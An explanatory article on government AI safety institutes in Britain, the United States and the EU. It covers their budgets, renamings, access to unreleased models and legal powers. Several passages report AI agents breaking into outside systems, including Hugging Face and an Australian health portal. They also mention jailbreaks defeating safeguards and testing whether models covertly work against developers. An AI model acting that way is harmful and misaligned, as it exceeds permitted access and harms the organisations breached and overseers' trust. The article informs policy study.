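# Public AI Safety Institutes and the Regulation of AI Across Borders

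## What AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and about ten other governments have since set up similar bodies. Most are small research organisations with no power to give companies orders. The term "AI safety institute" is still used, although some of the institutes have changed their names. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The American one, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026.

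### Models, weights and evaluations

The institutes work mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose because they can draft letters, write software and answer questions about virology, while a program that only reads X-rays is not. This breadth is a large part of what worries governments, since such a model can develop a dangerous skill that nobody intended it to have. As newer models become more capable, a model can fall behind the frontier within a year.

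A model of this sort is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them gradually until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Later rounds reward useful answers. The process can take months and many thousands of specialised chips, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

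Most companies at the frontier therefore keep their weights private and sell hosted access. Customers send requests to computers owned by the provider or a cloud company, and receive only the answers. The provider can see what customers ask, close an account, or withdraw the model from everyone. It can also maintain safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring.

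The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it until it no longer refuses requests, and keep it even if the developer later withdraws it. Other companies can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a hosted model is not always closed. The AI Security Institute compared leading open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from Chinese developers, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. For cyber tasks, testing a closed frontier model therefore gives some months' notice of what open models will be able to do.

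An evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it will do when someone asks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American institute's web page, states that evaluations "assess and compare how AI models perform on different tasks". To test for hacking ability, for example, testers build a simulated company network (a cyber range), give the model a hacker's tools and a goal such as reaching a file on a locked server, let it try many times, and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets. They may then put similar requests to the version that customers will use, with its safeguards on, to find out whether a determined user can get round them.

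These results measure different things, since a model can be very good at breaking into networks and still refuse nearly every request to do so. A low score in the cyber range could also understate a model's ability if the testers failed to get the best out of it. When an outside body does this testing before a model is released to customers, it is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

### What an institute does, and how it differs from its neighbours

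Besides the testing that gets the institutes into the news, the AI Security Institute (AISI) researches safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage from a model that pursues something else). It reports its findings to ministers. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so its work is mainly for the government rather than for AI companies or consumers.

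In a recent example of this advice, AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Such a letter doesn't oblige companies to do anything, but Burnham took its conclusions to a parliamentary committee the next day and used it to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries.

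Regulators work differently from AI safety institutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses the American car-safety agency as a comparison. That agency crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data, and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. AI safety institutes can test models and sometimes publish the results, but almost none can set binding standards. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which evaluates models as an institute does and also enforces a statute as a regulator does.

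The line between an institute and a standards body is harder to see in Washington, because the institute, CAISI, is part of a standards body, NIST. A standard is an agreed written method or specification that any company may adopt without a government examining its product. An evaluation is a finding about one model, and testers often have to produce it before anyone has agreed on a method. CAISI tests models and also works on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. NIST says it aims to foster "industry-led" standards and protocols for agents, which means companies do the drafting.

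AI companies have safety teams that run many of the same tests, usually earlier and with fuller access to the model. These teams can argue from the inside for delaying a release, but they work for an employer that wants to sell the product, and outsiders learn only as much of their findings as the company publishes. An institute has nothing to sell, though it usually depends on the company's goodwill to see an unreleased model at all. It can also add knowledge that companies mostly lack. CAISI, for instance, develops evaluation methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, according to NIST. People in those agencies know things about weapons and cyber-attacks that no company could look up.

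### The main institutes compared

| Body | Founded | Host | Published budget or staff | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None |
| United States: CAISI (CAISSI since October 2026) | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | None; voluntary agreements |
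| European Union: AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission, technology department | — | Yes: can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024, out of a centre founded in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology authority | S$10 million a year | None |
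| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year planned; at least 30 staff | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Draws on existing public bodies | None |
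| India: AI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Up to 200 million rupees to begin with | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | None |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association (nearest equivalent) | February 2025 | Several universities and research institutes | — | None |

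Most of the figures for the smaller institutes date from their founding, and current spending may differ. The rows also cover different kinds of organisation. India's institute is a hub that assigns projects to universities and other partners. The Chinese association is a coalition of existing research organisations, formed in large part to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. A separate regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the power to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market.

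Funding is the biggest difference between the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the others. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputing worth more than £1.5 billion. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million. Although most of the leading developers are American, the American institute's budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News.

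The gap will widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It would nearly double AISI's annual funding if spread over two years, and add a little more than a third if spread over five.

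### The changes of name in London and Washington

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the change would renew the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, also included a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the national security agencies. Observers took the new name to mean that the institute would no longer work on subjects such as algorithmic bias and freedom of speech.

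After the renaming, the institute's work remained broader than its new name. According to techUK (2025), a trade association's summary of the research agenda that AISI published that May, evaluating open and proprietary models was still a cornerstone, and the effects of AI on society were still among the gaps in knowledge to close. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was funding 60 projects on alignment, a topic central to the old meaning of "safety". It also ran large experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions, with results published in the journal *Science*, and studied how many people in Britain turn to AI for emotional support. Neither topic fits easily under weapons, hacking or fraud. The renaming seems to have added an emphasis on crime and national security without ending much of the earlier research, although any work the institute dropped without announcing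 it would be harder to detect from its own publications.

In July 2026 Burnham's new government also moved AISI, along with responsibility for AI strategy, from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the American renaming in harsher terms on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* treated this as a sharp ideological break. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read the change more favourably and welcomed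 "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The list of tasks that the Commerce Department published partly supports both readings. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers, the guidelines, and the evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It gained the tasks of examining adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour, and of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task fits poorly with the others, because foreign governments that might want to rely on CAISI's test results will also face CAISI as an opponent of their rules.

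CAISI continued to test models. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI also announced new testing agreements with three large American developers on 5 May, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This work suggests that CAISI did much the same work as its predecessor, with more attention to China.

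The name changed again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything, but the order gives the phrase the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The institute's subject therefore stayed the same, and the wording of its tasks is nearly identical to that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of its published work still carries the name CAISI.

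Other changes in Washington during 2026 matter more than the name. The administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Before August the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress began to ask why. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by early November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.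 According to ABC News, some critics fear that findings unwelcome to the industry will now be softened or held back, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

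## Why governments set up institutes before they had AI laws

The British institute, the oldest, grew out of a programme to increase the use of AI in the British economy. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT). The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about productivity, "sovereign" national capability and trials in public services within six months. Safety mattered mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the one that had procured Britain's Covid vaccines, and hoped it would move as quickly.

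The purpose of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce changed within months. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018, became chair in June, and the UK government put safety research first when it described his job in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while its work on public services and national capability stayed in the technology department. Safety research, which had played a supporting role in the plan seven months earlier, was the part Britain made permanent.

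### The speech, the summit and the American announcement

*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) made the fullest case for testing before legislating. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. In the most extreme and unlikely cases, he said, people could lose control of it completely, though they did not need to worry about that yet. Britain would build up the government's ability to evaluate models, with a safety institute at the centre, and would not "rush to regulate".

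He gave two reasons for not legislating. He favoured a standing presumption towards innovation, and he argued that nobody could write laws that "make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". An institute that does its job gradually removes the second reason, but a presumption against regulating can last as long as the government that holds it.

The summit met on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They accepted that the capabilities behind the main risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and that serious, even catastrophic, harm was possible. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety,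 including through testing. The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop "relevant public sector capability". Each would also write its own policies, which could differ with its circumstances and legal system, but none promised to pass a law.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union went further and reached an understanding on safety testing with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. According to a UK government press release, the participants agreed that governments have a role in ensuring outside testing, so that developers would no longer be the only ones judging the safety of their frontier models. The governments also shared an ambition to fund public testing capacity. In his closing speech,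 *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the British and American decisions to found institutes had made this agreement possible.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had announced the American institute the day before at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she presented it alongside an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, that President Biden had signed earlier that week. She said the order would require developers to submit their safety test results to the government. She called the companies' voluntary promises "an initial step" and wanted Congress to legislate. *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) lists the new institute's tasks, which mostly concerned standards for testing models, for their safety and security,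 and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also provide test environments for researchers.

The British and American governments could set up their institutes without asking their legislatures. The British institute took over an existing taskforce and its staff, and the American one became part of NIST, which the Commerce Department already ran. A law on frontier models would have needed a majority in Parliament or Congress and some agreement about what to forbid. Institutes therefore came first partly because they were easier to create.

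### Four arguments for testing first

One argument for public institutes was that developers should not be the only people who test their own products. Sunak gave three reasons why the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework": only the developers were testing, they didn't always understand what their models could become capable of, and competition pushed them to build quickly. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), added that developers had no common testing standard and that outsiders could not verify their results.

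Sunak overstated the first premise. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The founding document stated only that most testing happened inside the companies. Even with this correction, the argument supports testing by any independent body, including a university or an auditing firm. To justify a government institute, Sunak also needed the premise that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. This is convincing for chemical and biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but less so for other subjects on the institute's original list, such as biased outputs or effects on users' mental health.

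A state must be able to measure something before it can write good rules for it. A rule about dangerous capabilities needs a threshold, which in turn needs a test that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it. No government had such tests in 2023, so the founding document presented the institute as a way for ministers to understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances.

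Sunak's question about how to write laws for something poorly understood justifies delaying capability limits, such as a ban on releasing any model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but not the many useful laws that need no capability threshold. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out ten weaknesses in British safeguards that a Commons committee listed in 2026. They include the lack of statutory powers to access models, the absence of mandatory incident reporting, and weak protection for whistleblowers. Parliament could have acted on all three in 2023 without being able to measure models' capabilities, and a legal right of access would have made measuring them easier.

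**Expertise takes years to build, and a government needs it before a crisis.** Few people have worked on frontier models, and companies compete hard to hire them, so a ministry that starts looking during an emergency will find them too late. Hogarth reported that when he arrived in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. By 30 October, according to Hogarth (2023), they had 150.

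Adding up everyone's years can make a team look more experienced than it is, since fifteen veterans and fifty recent graduates can produce the same total. Still, the team was soon able to do real work. Almost eight months after the start, the AI Safety Institute reported in its third progress report that it had begun testing models before release. By May 2024 it had over 30 technical researchers, according to *Our fourth progress report* (2024). A government with money and the prime minister's attention evidently needed months, rather than years, to get a first team working, but even months are too long once something has gone wrong. When OpenAI admitted in 2026 that a combination of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a government with no testers of its own would have depended heavily on OpenAI's account of what those models could do.

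A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. The British writer David Collingridge described this as a "dilemma of control" in his book *The social control of technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must still be able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely coincide. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, he continued, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", because by then businesses, habits and investments have grown up around the technology.

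Early institutes try to get round the first half of the dilemma by finding harmful effects while the technology is still easy to change. If tests before release show that a model can help with an attack, the developer can retrain it or hold it back fairly easily. But Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He recommended making decisions that people could later reverse and keeping the technology flexible enough to correct. That advice supports rules about how companies release models, since a developer cannot take back open weights. The Commons committee's list of ten weaknesses also includes insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. Collingridge's argument therefore supports some early rules at least as much as it supports early testing.

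### How far models can move while a bill is going through

People often cite the speed of AI progress as a reason to prefer an institute to a statute. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. If a country takes two years to turn a proposal into a law in force, that rate allows 5.1 doublings, or about a 34-fold increase. If models could complete a one-hour task when officials began drafting, they could complete a 34-hour task, most of a working week, when the law took effect.

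The result depends heavily on the doubling time and on how long the law takes. With a doubling time of eight months, the increase over the same two years would be only eightfold. With the original 4.7 months, it would be roughly sixfold for a law that took one year and about 200-fold for one that took three.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant for two years, which is a long time to extend a trend measured over a short and unusual period. Later models exceeded the trend, so the estimate may prove too low, although that jump doesn't guarantee equally fast progress over the next two years. The figure of 34 refers to the length of test tasks. A model that can handle tasks 34 times as long isn't 34 times as dangerous, since the harm depends on who has access to it, its safeguards and how well the targets defend themselves.

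If a bill takes two years to become binding, a capability limit fixed at the start would probably be out of date before anyone had to obey it. An institute can rewrite its tests in a few weeks. Parliament could get much the same flexibility by passing a law that sets out duties and lets a regulator revise the technical limits, using measurements from the institute. Each month's delay in starting the bill lets the models get further ahead.

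### The objections, and how they have held up

Some critics thought from the beginning that Sunak was offering an institute in place of a law. *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023), in the socialist daily Morning Star, reported complaints from unions and experts that his light-touch approach failed to protect workers. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that employees and businesses wanted clearer rules too. Defenders could answer that the founding document did not propose the institute as a substitute for law. The institute was "not a regulator", its findings would inform the regulatory framework, and ministers would legislate on better evidence. Harris had asked for legislation in the same speech that announced the American institute.

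Three years later Britain still has the institute and no general AI law. Keir Starmer's Labour government promised comprehensive legislation that never appeared, and there has been no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider compulsory testing if it came to seem the right mechanism, and described Britain's access to unreleased models as "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. By October he was saying "We will legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports both statements.

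The critics were right about what would happen in Britain, but it is harder to say whether the institute caused it. A minister who already gets access to models through goodwill has less reason to use parliamentary time to secure it by law, and Narayan's August remarks fit that explanation. They would fit equally well if the government simply didn't want to regulate, and Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation suggests that his government didn't. The European Union's AI Office also shows that testing and a statute can coexist.

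The complaint that institutes favour speculative risks over present harms came from scientists as well as campaigners. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering at the university, doubted the value of thinking about long-term risks, arguing that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random. Within government, Harris said that a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is "existential for him", and that AI safety should cover such harms as well as threats to humanity as a whole.

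The British government said its institute would cover both current harms and possible future ones. The founding document listed bias, privacy, discrimination and damage to democracy among the first things to evaluate, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The later change of name to "Security" weakened that commitment, at least on bias. One of the supposedly speculative risks became real in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and it was useful to have a team that had practised measuring hacking ability. The break-ins don't settle the question of loss of control, where the evidence is still disputed. The man with the cancelled health plan needs an enforceable right against his insurer, which no testing institute could have given him, however it divided its time.

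Most of the evidence for the objection that the institute was too close to AI companies comes from its own founding documents. Hogarth came from technology investment. His first recruits included people with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, and the government planned to borrow more staff from industry. The institute also depended on the companies for access to the models it was supposed to test. People in that position may hesitate to offend a firm that they used to work for, hope to work for later, or need help from, a problem that scholars of regulation call capture.

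The Taskforce replied that it followed the ordinary civil-service rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs officials take after they leave. It also had little choice, since almost everyone who understood frontier models had worked at or with the companies that built them. An institute that cannot approve or block a product also has less to offer a company than a regulator does. Any bias would more likely show in which tests it runs or how gently it words a result, where outsiders would struggle to notice it. Some evidence suggests the institute was not extremely timid. In May 2024 it reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that talk a model out of its refusals, could defeat the safeguards of the public models it had tested. None of this shows that companies have captured the institute, but it does depend on their goodwill, and rules about officials' next jobs do not address that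 dependence.

The last doubts are about whether the institute was set up too early. The science of evaluation was young in 2023, and the government acknowledged in the institute's founding document that tests might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards worked. Government backing for unreliable tests could have given people false reassurance. The government tried to prevent this by stating that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The institute's early results were also modest. When it tested public models in April 2024, it found that they had some useful and potentially harmful knowledge but struggled in some areas.

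Despite those results, there were reasons to found the institutes early. Testers learn largely by testing, and measuring a trend such as the 4.7-month doubling requires results from several generations of models. Researchers can partly rebuild such a series later by running old models again, if the developers still offer them. But they cannot go back and test a model in the weeks before its release, when the developer could still have fixed what they found.

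### What the early start had made possible by 2026

At Bletchley, Sunak wanted the institute ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024. It met that aim at least in part, and its later record is better than the sceptics of 2023 had reason to expect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and with drawing skilled people into government at lower salaries than companies pay. Several other institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the testing software that AISI released for free in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that founding AISI looks like "a more shrewd bet with each passing day". They are sympathetic observers, but most of what they list would have been hard to achieve if the institute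 had started only in 2026.

An early start did not guarantee an institute steady support. The United States announced its institute in the same week as the United Kingdom, and most of the leading developers were based in the United States, but the US institute has had less money and less stable leadership. Steady funding probably explains more of the difference between the two institutes than anything either government decided in November 2023.

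Starting early did not give Britain any power over a company that refuses to cooperate. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in September 2026 that British regulators cannot test a model before release or stop the release if they think the risk unacceptable. The Commons committee found that developers still apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks and prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. Such a proposal is easier to make in a country that already has people who can do the tests, and to that extent setting up an institute before legislating has worked as Sunak described.

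Britain missed an opportunity in 2023 to give AISI a legal right of access to AI models. The leading companies were then volunteering their models to a friendly government, and few could easily have objected to a law requiring what they had just promised. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Britain lost its early access for 17 days. If ministers now want to make access compulsory, they will have to negotiate with the US government as well as the companies.

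## How an institute gets access to a model, and what its findings can change

An institute needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. Testing a closed model that is already on sale is nearly as easy, because a tester can open an account like any other customer. Unreleased closed models are harder to test, and they are the ones governments most want to see. For these, an institute in Britain or the United States depends on the developer at almost every step.

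### From the agreement to the release decision

A developer must first agree to testing. The major developers give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reports. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The agreements evidently let a developer hold back a particular model, and outsiders often can't tell which models a company has submitted. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan replied for the government that it does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

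The developer also chooses the kind of access. Testers can check whether the safeguards work through the ordinary customer interface, but when the model refuses a request, they learn little about what it could have done.

A developer can give an institute a version of its model with the safeguards switched off, and only the developer can do this for a closed model. AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in this form for a hacking test that it published in December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results show what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights.

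Testers need a company's internal material to answer some questions. To find out whether a model would covertly work against its developer, for example, they may need to see its training data, monitoring records, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI has promised four private evaluators this kind of access, along with source code and conversations with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

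A developer would give an institute the most access by handing over the model's weights. The institute could then retrain the model, examine its internal workings and run any test without the developer watching. But it would also become a target for thieves and foreign intelligence services, so a company whose business depends on keeping its weights private has little reason to agree.

The developer largely sets the timetable too, because it decides when to hand over a model and when to launch it. GPT-6 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest cyber test lasted 42.6 hours, so fewer than four such runs fit into a week one after another. Testers with enough computing power can run several copies at once, but with a week's notice they can mostly use only the tests they already have. AISI's hardest cyber test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI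 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI then reports what it found and recommends ways to reduce the risks. The company decides whether to follow the advice, whether to let AISI test the repaired version, and when to release the model. AISI can warn ministers, but its report does not give them the power to stop a release.

### Three legal bases

In the United States, CAISI also works by agreement with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined its earlier partners in May 2026. The administration has since set up a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 for reviewing frontier models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, reports that five senators complained on 4 August that basic questions about the framework were unanswered and that the government's standards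 for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque.

The American arrangement is less voluntary in practice than the British one. CAISI has no greater legal powers than AISI, but other parts of the US government can take a product off the market. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models immediately, without disclosing its reasons. A company that has seen this happen to itself or a competitor will think hard before refusing a request from the White House.

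The European Union's AI Office gets its powers from a statute, the AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to investigate dangers to the Union as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and may demand access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including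 source code".

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, giving misleading answers or breaking the Act's other rules. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

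The Commission has been able to enforce these articles only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short for a contested case to pass through a request, an evaluation, a hearing and an appeal, so it is too early to judge how well the powers work. Outsiders may also find it hard to see the first uses, since the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to announce a request for information. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it sends a formal request or demands a change, and many disagreements will probably end at that stage.

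| Question | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether officials see the model? | The developer | The developer, sometimes under pressure from the White House | The Commission can demand access |
| What access can officials insist on? | None | None under the agreements | Documents, programming interfaces, source code and other technical means |
| What happens if the developer refuses? | No legal penalty | No penalty under the agreements | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
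| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer, unless the government uses another power, such as export controls | The developer, though the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Although the EU has powers and AISI has none, AISI has often seen models earlier. The Act lets a developer release a new model without the Commission's approval, even while officials are still reading the documents. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

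### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to AISI, although similar organisations in the United States had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had been left out of the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times's unnamed sources said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

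*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to offer it to more partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute lacked access. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint reports that de Zoete also said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

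Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. It said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, Politico relied on an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

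The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners, and that it could ask this "because they're American companies". The concern is reasonable, because defenders who get early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair those flaws before attackers find them. The British government wants the same advantage. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit.

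That reason explains why US agencies should have a model early, but it doesn't explain why an ally's testers should wait. Officials may have feared leaks, or not wanted any foreign government to hold such a tool while American networks were still exposed. Allied governments had reasons for urgency too. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

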